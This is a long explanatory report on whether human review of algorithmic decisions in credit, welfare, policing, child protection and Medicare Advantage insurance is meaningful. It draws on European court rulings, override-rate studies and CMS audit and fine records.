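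The override rate also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 100 of which score below its cut-off. Its staff refuse 97 of those 100. They also refuse 300 of the 900 applicants who passed, because of things they found in the files. The bank could truthfully report that its staff departed from the score in 303 cases, or 30% of all applications. But an applicant with a low score had only a 3% chance of a loan. A high overall override rate can therefore make reviewers look independent even if they almost always follow the scores that count against applicants.

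Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, would take the Court of Justice's reasoning further than the court has. Mike argues that several automated steps can together trigger the article if their combined effect on someone's livelihood, credit or access to services is large enough. Losing a single transaction would not count, but a flag or a lower ranking that affects a person's future opportunities would. On this view, software that only decided when to review a patient like Ms Keller might be covered in Europe, even if a nurse made each later decision carefully.

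### What Uber could not show

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what reviewers did. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs over opaque algorithms that managed, fined and dismissed them. Uber accused six drivers of fraud or other harmful activity and deactivated their accounts, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the three linked judgments.

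Uber argued that people had made these decisions. It said that software only flagged possible fraud, that employees in a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021 and held that the deactivations were not solely automated. On paper, Uber's procedure was stricter than most of the American statutes, which require only one reviewer.

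The appeal judges overturned that finding in April 2023. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court reports that, on the facts, the judges considered the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act" and the decisions therefore solely automated. WageIndicator's summary of the deactivation case notes that Uber described its process but gave no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then decided on the basis of the conversation. Requiring two employees to agree adds little if neither learns anything beyond what the software flagged.

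Ola was in a weaker position, because the District Court had already found in 2021 that its software, with no human involved, docked drivers' pay for supposedly invalid rides. On appeal, the judges set out a standard very close to the 2017 guidelines, which require monitoring to be meaningful and not a token act. According to WageIndicator, they held that Ola had wrongly rejected drivers' requests for information and that its answers had to be complete enough for drivers to understand or challenge a decision.

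The court also refused to let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. The drivers did not immediately get their data, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a further ruling against the company in October 2023 for failing to comply.

### The Austrian job seekers

Austria's courts reached the opposite result, after five years and a change of legal test. The case concerned AMAS, a statistical tool that the public employment service, the AMS, began developing in 2016. AMAS used characteristics such as age, gender, education, health and career history to estimate how likely a job seeker was to find work, then placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. People in the low group could still use 90 to 95% of support measures but not the expensive specialist training,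 according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade press report.

The AMS planned to make the tool mandatory for its advisers from January 2021, but the data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020. The authority conceded that internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers, but it argued that those guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody outside the AMS could enforce them. Shorter appointments might also lead advisers to routinely adopt the software's value.

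The Federal Administrative Court disagreed in December 2020. Under the guidelines, advisers were to discuss the result with the job seeker, record any disagreement and then decide for themselves, and the AMS had trained its staff not to accept the number unquestioningly. The judges considered this enough to take AMAS outside Article 22. They treated whether advisers would follow the guidelines as a separate question that they did not have to resolve.

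Three years later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, set that judgment aside. It had waited for the SCHUFA ruling, and it applied the same reasoning to a score that one organization both produced and used. The court held that AMAS could be an automated decision even though advisers had the final say, because a purely formal separation between the score and the decision makes no difference. Training and instructions might show that the grouping did not rest *exclusively* on AMAS, but the tool could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back. Those findings matter to the AMS because the judges saw nothing in its governing statute that would authorize an automated decision of this kind.

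The AMS won again on 1 September 2025. This time the Federal Administrative Court examined the advisers' role in much more detail, as PPC Land reports:

- Advisers always interviewed the job seeker before assessing that person's prospects.
- They could correct the AMAS value, and had to do so when their own assessment differed. The software could not then overwrite the correction.
- The training covered things the tool ignored, such as motivation, debts and housing.
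- An adviser who doubted a result could see an explanation of it and ask a designated colleague to check it.
- Offices tracked corrections, so that managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the software's value.

The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court replied that it saw no indication that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the instructions and controls.

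This is the best description so far of human involvement that a European court will accept, but most of it concerns how the AMS designed the process, and Uber's procedure also sounded adequate until judges asked for examples of it working. The AMS tool had run as a pilot since late 2018 and never became mandatory. It would now be hard to count how often advisers corrected it, because the agency had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, its head told the Austrian news agency APA (VOL.AT, *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*).

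The court did not allow an ordinary appeal against the ruling, but according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the authority could still bring an extraordinary one. The AMS says it will not revive the tool in any case.

### Who holds the evidence

Uber and the AMS both had a strong reason to insist that people were making the decisions, because Article 22 would then not apply. In Austria, human decision-making can also free an organization from having to explain the software's logic. If nobody can tell a nominal reviewer from a real one, the nominal reviewer provides the same benefits and costs much less.

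The organization usually holds the records that would distinguish a real review from a formality. It writes the staff instructions, sets the quotas and keeps the access logs and override figures. An applicant sees a refusal and perhaps a sentence saying that an employee made it. OQ could not even find out which facts had gone into her score.

The GDPR partly makes up for this by requiring organizations to be able to show that they comply with its basic principles. The Uber appeal shows how much can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Uber lost because it could not show that its risk team's work made a difference, and the drivers did not have to prove that the team had ignored their files.

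A ruling on the right to an explanation gives applicants another way to obtain evidence. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that invokes trade secrets must let a regulator or court weigh them against the person's rights. As Mike notes, the court saw the explanation as mainly a way for people to use their Article 22 rights, including the right to contest the decision.

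Such an explanation can also show that a review was only a formality. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that an employee weighed her whole file, while the scoring company explains that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. She can then ask what else the employee weighed. Mike describes a similar standard that Sweden's data protection authority applied to Klarna, a bank, in 2022. Klarna had listed the types of data it used, but the authority also wanted it to disclose the circumstances that always lead to refusal, in which a reviewer has nothing to decide.

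However, the explanation covers only the software, not how long the employee spent on the file or what the employee read. A more serious obstacle is that a person may have to prove that an automated decision took place before getting the explanation that would help prove it. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) heard a dispute over a credit score that a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had found that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, and had upheld an order to explain the score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this because the lower court had found only that an automated decision was possible and had not identified a concrete one about the person concerned.

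Courts elsewhere may apply this right to information more broadly. Mike cites a survey of European case law by Metikoš and Ausloos, which found that national courts disagree on whether the right applies only to decisions under Article 22. Under the Austrian approach, an organization that successfully presents its human review as real also avoids having to explain the score.

### Newer definitions

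*When is a decision automated* criticizes the all-or-nothing legal definitions behind these disputes, arguing that they do not capture the many systems that assist people without replacing them. Lawmakers in the UK and California have since written new definitions, but both still draw a line between automated decisions and other decisions.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK version of Article 22. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which puts into statute the word "meaningful" that European regulators had to supply. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. This resembles the SCHUFA approach, because heavy reliance on a score counts against the claim that a human decided. But the Act does not specify how much profiling is too much, and ministers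 can make regulations on which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more detail in guidance on AI that it wrote before the Act. Under the guidance, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the software's recommendation, consider all the available input data and other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The ICO also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This warning is probably the most useful sentence in any of these texts for someone challenging a decision, because frequent agreement can still be innocent, but the organization has to show that it is.

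The Act also makes it less important whether a decision is labeled solely automated. It permits most solely automated decisions as long as the organization informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and offers human intervention. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender can therefore automate its refusals openly and has less reason to hire someone to approve them all.

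California's privacy agency completed its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An investigator could check each part by questioning the reviewer, for example about what a score of 62 means or what else was in the file.

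An earlier California draft would also have covered tools whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, but the agency dropped that wording. As a result, a lender could rely very heavily on a score and still fall outside the rules if an employee properly analysed the file, whereas in Europe the score might itself count as a decision. The rules' list of significant decisions includes lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare services, but not insurance.

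In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The new text would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed and specify that an organization can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would not have defined meaningful human involvement, but like the UK Act, it would have given organizations less reason to use a nominal reviewer, because more of them could automate lawfully without one.

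The change now looks less likely. Member states discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that this text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The European Parliament must also agree to any final text. In its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), Austria's data protection authority predicted that negotiations would take at least two to three years. The omnibus that Parliament and Council agreed on in May 2026 is a separate measure on the EU's AI Act, as the technology law society SCL explains in *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

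### Tests for a real file

European law does not govern the kind of file that Ms Keller's plan would hold, but an outsider who obtained that file, with the access logs and the staff instructions, could still apply these tests.

The logs could show whether the reviewer opened the patient's chart before ending coverage, for how long, and whether the reviewer saw the nursing notes or only a summary. The instructions would show whether the reviewer could extend the stay without a supervisor's permission, and the software would show whether an extension stayed in effect. These are versions of the authority and information tests in the guidelines, and they can be applied without knowing what the reviewer was thinking.

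Written reasons are better evidence of a real review if they include a fact that the software did not have. "Patient can now climb two steps with a rail" is specific to Ms Keller, and her physiotherapist can confirm or deny it, whereas "Patient has met her mobility goals" could appear in thousands of files. A note of a telephone call to the facility would be stronger evidence, because it can be checked against the facility's records. Uber had no comparable evidence to offer.

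Checks on a single file are much better at exposing a sham review than at proving a real one. A physician who never opened the chart cannot have considered it, but one who kept it open for 15 minutes may not have read it. A regulator relying on such checks would catch the plan that approves refusals in 1.2 seconds, but might miss one whose reviewers read everything and still defer to the predicted date.

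Deference of that kind can be detected only across many files, most simply by comparing applicants just below and just above a cut-off. Applicants who score 59 and 61 on a credit test are nearly the same risk. If a bank with a cut-off of 60 refuses 95% of those who score 59 and 10% of those who score 61, its staff are probably not weighing the applications independently. This is stronger evidence than a high rate of agreement, because a careful reviewer would also agree often with an accurate score but would rarely treat two almost identical groups so differently.

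For nursing stays, the equivalent test is to compare the day coverage ended with the day the software predicted. Patients recover at different speeds, so if 60 out of 100 lost coverage on exactly the predicted day, the prediction almost certainly influenced the result, either through the reviewers' judgment or through the timing of the reviews. The difference might not matter under the SCHUFA approach, since the decisions would draw strongly on the output either way. Under a definition like California's, which depends on what the reviewer knew and analysed, the plan could still argue that a qualified person had considered each case.

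Ms Keller could not run this comparison herself. She might get her own file on appeal, but she would also need the predicted and actual dates for hundreds of other patients. Only the plan, its software supplier, a regulator or a court could obtain those dates.

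## Do human reviewers depart from what the algorithm recommends?

Suppose that in one month the software at Ms Keller's plan recommends ending care for 300 patients. Reviewers who saw only the charts would disagree in 100 of those cases. The plan's reviewers also see the recommendation, and they disagree in 10. The plan can truthfully report an override rate of about 3%, but that rate doesn't show that the recommendation changed a reviewer's judgment in 90 cases.

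Suppose another plan has a better tool. Reading only the charts, its reviewers would disagree with the tool in 10 cases, and they still disagree in the same 10 after seeing its recommendations. This plan also reports an override rate of about 3%, although the software has not swayed its reviewers. We therefore cannot tell from a low override rate alone whether the tool is good or the review is nominal.

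The reviewers at Ms Keller's plan may have been right to change their minds. If 80 of the 90 patients had recovered enough to leave, deferring to the software left 10 patients without care they needed, but if only 20 had recovered, it left 70 without it. To judge a review process, a researcher needs to know what reviewers would decide without the software, what they decide with it, and what the right decision was, but an ordinary override log contains only the decisions they made with the software.

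The right decision can be hard to establish. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's rules on human oversight, uses hiring as an example. A software provider may define fairness statistically, while the person overseeing the software has to respect discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition. Without a known correct answer, it is hard to tell whether automation bias influenced the overseer. Ms Keller's case is easier because a clinician can examine her, though two good clinicians might still disagree about whether she would be safe at home.

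### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in profile III had no right to the regular training and employment programmes. Polish law required the help to suit each person's needs. Caseworkers made the final choice of profile, but they changed fewer than 4% of the profiles the algorithm recommended.

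Deference explains this case better than accuracy does. The algorithm added up points for the answers to 24 questions. The labour ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and split the rest equally between the other two, without analysing what the people in each group needed. If caseworkers had assessed those needs independently, they would probably have disagreed with the algorithm much more often. They also had to give reasons only when they chose a different profile, so agreeing took less work.

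However, the 4% figure leaves out some of the caseworkers' influence. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by a German internet research institute, reports that many caseworkers treated the computer's result as final, others treated the profile as part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. A caseworker who wanted a different profile could choose a different answer to the question about the main obstacle to finding work, which had 22 possible answers. The system would then record that the caseworker agreed with the algorithm. A nurse who enters a patient's mobility score into an insurer's software could influence its recommendation in the same way.

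Spain's VioGén system, in use since 2007, rates the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again. Police officers complete a questionnaire with 35 indicators, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, each linked to a set of protection measures. The Interior Ministry's protocol lets officers raise the level but not lower it. They left it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 figure cited in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organization that had no access to the system's data. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a version of a New York Times investigation, reports much the same figure from officials, although police are trained to overrule the score when the evidence warrants it.

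Workload seems to affect whether officers depart from the score. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the score even more when the Covid-19 pandemic added to their work. Raising a rating also creates work, because a higher level requires the police to do more.

According to the investigation, VioGén had rated 55 of the 98 women (56%) in a judicial review of killings at negligible or low risk when police assessed them. Between 2015 and 2021, 87 to 94% of all active cases were in those two levels. The groups are not strictly comparable, but the lower share among the women killed suggests that the ratings carried some information about danger. Officers could have raised any of the 55 ratings, and nobody knows how many they would have set higher if they had assessed the women without seeing a score.

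Since 2015, Spanish law has required public bodies to arrange supervision and auditing of fully automated administrative acts. The rule doesn't cover VioGén because an officer takes part, even though the officer nearly always accepts the result. Eticas argues that the law should also require independent audits of highly automated systems like VioGén.

Spain reformed the system in 2025. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) explains that VioGén 2 drops the "no risk" category and makes officers collect qualitative information about each woman's circumstances, partly to give them more room for their own judgment. The 95% figures predate these changes.

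### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, departed from their tool's recommendations far more often. They decide whether to send an investigator when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect to the county's hotline. Since August 2016, the tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicts a high enough risk that the child will be removed from home, it labels the investigation "mandatory", but staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves. Regulations require an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but in most other cases the county left the decision to staff.

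*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined 11,802 reports in which staff could choose whether to investigate. The tool clearly influenced them. Before the county introduced the tool, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71% of such cases. But they investigated only 66% of the cases that actually carried the label, rejecting about a third of the tool's strongest recommendations even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval.

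The cases that carried the label did not fully match those that qualified for it, because the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. This often happened when a database query returned zero for information that the county did hold. The researchers later recalculated the scores, which let them test whether staff had noticed the errors without being told.

Staff often departed from the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong. They investigated 57% of the cases it had wrongly labelled mandatory. Among cases that displayed a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these choices. The agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in that range whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

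Staff were worse at noticing overstated scores, except at the top of the scale. The "correct" score was only what the model would have calculated from the right data, so the study mainly shows that people can catch data errors. It is weaker evidence that they can tell when a properly working model gives a family the wrong score.

The researchers suggest several reasons. Staff heard what the caller said and could open the original records, which still contained the information the tool had read as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It may also have helped that the tool didn't explain its scores, because staff who saw a neat list of reasons might not have gone back to the records.

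The advantage of experience may fade as experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which also studied child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. An agency that measures overrides in the tool's first year could therefore overestimate how independent its staff will be later.

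### Judges

American judges have full legal authority over bail and sentencing, whatever a score or guideline recommends, but they correct some errors more readily than others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. Although people rather than software made these errors, they provide the same kind of test as the Allegheny fault. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly severe, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

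Such a pattern would matter a great deal in insurance. Suppose a tool underestimates how long 20 patients need to stay and overestimates it for 20 others, and the reviewers correct 15 of the overestimates and none of the underestimates. They would have removed more than a third of the errors, but every patient who was going to lose care too early would still lose it.

Research on judges who use risk scores raises a different concern, about the quality of their overrides. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) cite several studies that found questionable overrides, including Albright's work on bail decisions in Kentucky. Earlier research also found that officials overrode recommendations differently for different groups, which added to disparities. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found no such pattern in Allegheny, where adherence did not differ between Black and white families' cases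 in a way that would have worsened existing racial disparities. There is little randomized evidence on judges, and one trial that Grimon and Mills mention evaluated a single judge.

### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a tool they knew to be biased. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

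The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose which person in each pair to hire for the sums or lend to, earning more if that person did well. A third of the professionals worked alone, a third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

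Participants followed the advice only weakly. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. They followed the biased model as much as the fair one.

Yet the advice changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians. Even weak advice can reverse a bias. In a hypothetical set of 100 evenly matched pairs, if recruiters pick the woman 52 times when working alone and 47 times after seeing biased advice, a difference of only five choices turns a preference for women into one for men.

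This is the opposite of the problem with a 3% override rate. An employer could report that its staff rejected nearly half of the tool's clear recommendations, and a regulator might accept this as proof of meaningful human involvement, even though the tool still determined which group did better.

The Commission's two public summaries of the study stress different findings, and both fit the data. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasized that they were just as likely to follow a tool whether or not it was designed to be fair. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and not automation bias. This is evidence against the view that people simply approve whatever an algorithm recommends, at least when they are choosing for themselves in a short online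 task with a few euros at stake.

### Are the overrides right?

The same experiment supports the doubt that human judgment improves on the machine's. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model. Those who received a model's advice rejected so much of it that they earned no more than those who worked alone. They also overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences about nationality and gender, so their departures reduced accuracy and reintroduced bias.

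The models' advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers trained them on the same pool of applicants that the professionals later chose from and did not test them on a separate group. The researchers also deliberately limited the models to the details that the professionals would see on the screen, such as age, education and an interview score, so the experiment gave the professionals no extra information. Without extra information, a person can improve on a prediction only by weighing the same facts better, and a statistical model is usually good at that.

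The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial had extra information. In one American county, teams of about five people decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could choose to consult a tool that scored the child's risk of being placed in foster care from 1 to 20. The teams kept full control of the decision, and they consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

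In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, children whose cases went to teams with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. These teams investigated no more families overall, but they chose better which families to investigate. Investigations of children with high scores did not increase, so the teams had not improved their choices by following the scores.

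Grimon and Mills offer an explanation that also applies to insurance. The tool predicted how much risk a child faced, but the teams had to decide whether an investigation would help. A child can be at high risk in a family that the agency already knows well, where another visit would add little. The teams' notes suggest that the score prompted them to discuss things it did not capture, such as changes in the family's circumstances. Similarly, a reviewer who departs from Ms Keller's 17-day prediction may still accept it as a forecast.

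The trial provides strong evidence that the tool helped people make decisions, but less direct evidence that people using it made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. Legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They conclude that people with the tool probably outperformed the algorithm on both children's welfare and equity. They also estimate that forcing the teams to investigate every high-scoring child would not have improved outcomes.

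Allegheny provides a similar comparison on race. If its tool had decided alone between August 2016 and May 2018, it would have sent investigators to 68% of the Black children reported and 50% of the white children, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the American research group GroupLens of its own study. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was smaller. Grimon and Mills also cite two evaluations that found smaller racial disparities in child protection after agencies adopted such tools. People and software together may therefore have treated families more equally than either would have alone. A smaller gap does not prove that the right families were investigated, though, and the two evaluations' results on children's welfare were less clear.

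Research on physicians is less encouraging. Grimon and Mills describe a pattern of people overriding algorithms poorly in several fields, citing, among other examples, a medical experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) that used historical cases. Grimon and Mills caution that results from such experiments may not apply to complex social decisions made in real time.

These results conflict much less if overrides help mainly when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks. The hotline staff could see records that the tool had misread, while the recruiters had only the model's inputs. For Ms Keller, this means that a nurse who reads about the two steps at her front door can improve on a prediction made the day she arrived. A physician who sees only a summary written by the same software is closer to the recruiters' position and might do no better than the software, or worse.

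This advantage may also shrink as software improves. The Polish and Spanish systems added up weighted answers to a questionnaire, and the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial was a form of regression based on past child welfare records. None of them could process a nurse's notes or a telephone call. Newer AI systems can, so reviewers will less often have information that the software could not use. If the software is accurate, fewer of their departures from its recommendations will be corrections. This strengthens Huq's case for well-tested machine decisions, but it does not show that insurers' tools already perform that well.

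### Physicians who review for insurers

Public evidence on insurers' reviewers is much weaker. No published studies seem to compare what insurers' clinicians decide with and without the software's recommendation. The public has only scattered evidence, such as ProPublica's report that reviewers at Cigna spent 1.2 seconds per claim and lawsuits over nH Predict which allege that staff faced discipline for departing from its predictions.

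Some findings from welfare offices should carry over to physicians. Like the senior hotline staff in Allegheny, physicians learned to make judgments without a tool, and a patient's chart contains information that a prediction leaves out. Physicians who look at the chart should be able to recognize a bad recommendation.

Whether reviewers look at the records depends on how much time they have. A physician who spends a second or two on a claim cannot open the record. Child protection teams also work fast, often deciding within minutes, but in that time one member looks up the family's records while another takes notes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research on automation bias, which found that time pressure and complex tasks can both increase reliance on software. Eticas's report on the pandemic in Spain suggests the same. A production target could therefore reduce a competent reviewer's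 role to a formality, even if the software and the law stay the same.

The employers' interests also differ, because an insurer gains from a wrong refusal, whereas an Allegheny supervisor had no obvious reason to prefer a wrong score to a right one. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Only 13 people were interviewed, and they were discussing hiring and lending, but an insurer's salaried physician is in a similar position.

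*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research showing that people who expect to answer for their decisions are less prone to automation bias, and suggests that this could matter for visible officials such as elected judges. An insurer's reviewer signs refusals but works out of public view, and few patients appeal. Having to sign probably reduces the bias somewhat, but less than ruling in public does for a judge.

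The type of task also matters. According to the same paper, most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do. Deciding whether Ms Keller needs skilled care today is closer to a diagnosis. If the distinction holds, insurers' reviewers may defer to the algorithm more readily than the recruiters did, and the recruiters' low rate of agreement would be a poor guide to how often insurers' reviewers agree with it.

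Bad overrides are less dangerous to patients in insurance review. The Medicare rules require a clinician only for refusals, so a clinician who overrides the software's proposal gives the patient more care. If the override is mistaken, the insurer pays for care the patient did not need. Other customers may end up bearing that cost, but it is not the harm that worries most patients. Patients do not have this protection when the software only schedules the review. On day 14, Ms Keller's reviewer could end her care earlier or later than the software predicted.

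An insurer could measure its reviewers' independence fairly cheaply by asking a second group of physicians to decide 100 cases in which the software recommended refusal, using the charts but without seeing the recommendation. If the second group approved 33 and the original reviewers had approved three, about 30 refusals were due to the recommendation or to the conditions under which the original reviewers worked. A clinician with no stake in the result would then have to examine the disputed cases to find out how many of those 30 patients should have received care.

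## Do regulators enforce the requirement?

An insurer has little reason to test its reviewers this way unless a regulator might ask for the results or fine it over them. Regulators have acted against companies for automatic refusals, but mostly where no human had reviewed the decision. CMS lists no fines from its 2024 or 2025 oversight of Medicare Advantage for refusing medical services without considering the patient's circumstances.

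| Regime | Who enforces it | Known fines and payments | Did any rest on missing individual review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | CMS | 28 fines from 2024 and 2025 oversight, about $4.5 million in total | None listed |
| Self-insured employer plans | US Department of Labor | At least $20.25 million in the UMR settlement | Yes, for refusals in bulk |
| State-regulated insurance | Insurance regulators and attorneys general | Unclear | Unclear |
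| GDPR | National data protection authorities | Fines of €492,000 to €5 million in the cases below | Yes, where companies offered no human intervention |

### How CMS audits refusals

CMS audits a parent company rather than each of its plans. The company provides a complete list of its coverage decisions for a period, and auditors choose a sample and review the case files with the company's staff by video call. They check whether the company answered on time and followed the rules on coverage decisions and appeals. In 2025, CMS tried having auditors read the files before the call, which helped them spot problems earlier.

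CMS's *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* describes the first audits under the new Medicare Advantage rules. The 39 audits examined 36 companies, which covered almost 88% of Medicare Advantage enrollees. Auditors checked, among other things, whether companies used a physician or other professional with suitable expertise when they expected to refuse care as not medically necessary. CMS concluded that companies generally did, though it warned against judging their performance on the first year's findings. Its list of the new requirements it tested does not mention algorithms or the duty to base each decision on the patient's own record.

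Auditors found breaches of that duty anyway. Some reviewers had overlooked clinical information showing that the plan should approve a service, and a logic error in one system had caused unintended refusals.

The closest thing to an algorithm case in the 2024 audits involved special needs plans, Medicare Advantage plans for groups such as people with certain chronic illnesses. These plans must assess each member's health and write a care plan that addresses the results. One company instead used a system that sorted members into categories by health status, and let the category determine which conditions went into the care plan. In its memo on algorithms, CMS objects to using categories in place of individual assessments in the same way when making coverage decisions. But this case concerned care planning rather than a refusal of coverage, and CMS lists no fine for it.

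CMS conducted fewer audits in 2025 because of a bid protest, a formal dispute over a government contract. Auditors again found companies making coverage decisions without considering all the available information about the patient, according to CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*. CMS advised companies to give reviewers the complete clinical documents, so that they would not refuse necessary care based only on "abbreviated summaries of medical records". It offered this advice as a tip, not a new rule. CMS did not specify whether people or software had written the summaries, but Mello and colleagues had the same worry about those written by software.

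### What CMS fines companies for

None of the fines CMS imposed from its 2024 and 2025 oversight was for refusing a medical service such as a nursing stay. CMS imposed 14 fines totalling $2.92 million from 2024 and another 14 totalling $1.54 million from 2025. Of the 18 violations in the 2024 set, CMS classed ten as overcharging patients and eight as mishandling drug coverage. Of the 18 in the 2025 set, it classed 17 as errors in payments, cost sharing or subsidies, and one as rejecting drug claims because of mistakes about who was eligible.

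In both years, auditors found decisions that ignored patients' records, but CMS fined companies for other violations. This may be partly because the size of a fine depends mostly on how many enrollees the violation affected. If a billing system overcharges 4,000 people, the company can count them from its own data. But a clinician would have to reread the denied cases one at a time to count the patients whose reviewers overlooked something in their records.

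The fines are also tiny compared with the companies' revenue. The largest was $2 million, imposed on Centene for overcharging patients in 2021. Centene reported revenue of about $163 billion for 2024, so the fine equalled less than seven minutes of revenue. The seven fines from the 2024 program audits totalled $434,652, or about one cent for each of the 39 million people in the audited plans. UnitedHealth's only fine in the 2025 set was $48,869.

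Healthcare Dive (2025) calculated that CMS fined Medicare plans more in the first four months of 2025 than in the previous four years combined. But the fines would not deter a company that was saving money on care. If a plan wrongly ended 1,000 nursing stays and saved $2,000 on each, it would save $2 million, as much as Centene was fined. With any chance of avoiding the fine, the plan would profit on average.

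CMS can also terminate a company's contract or stop it from enrolling new members, which could cost the company far more than these fines. CMS imposed the enrolment bans it lists for 2024 and 2025 on plans that spent too little of their premiums on care, lacked a required contract with a state, or were financially weak. A large Medicare Advantage company can therefore expect an audit, but it has little reason to expect a serious penalty for a careless medical review.

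In 2024, CMS proposed guardrails for AI that it never finalized. They would probably have made little difference, because they dealt with bias and discrimination and would have given auditors little help in deciding whether a reviewer had considered a particular patient's chart.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examines whether refusals were correct, which is a better measure of the quality of review than who signed them. For a 2022 report, its experts reread a set of refusals by Medicare Advantage companies. They judged that 13% of the prior authorization refusals and 18% of the refusals to pay were mistakes, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022). Some companies had applied clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules or had demanded unnecessary documents. Others had made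 errors in manual or computerized review.

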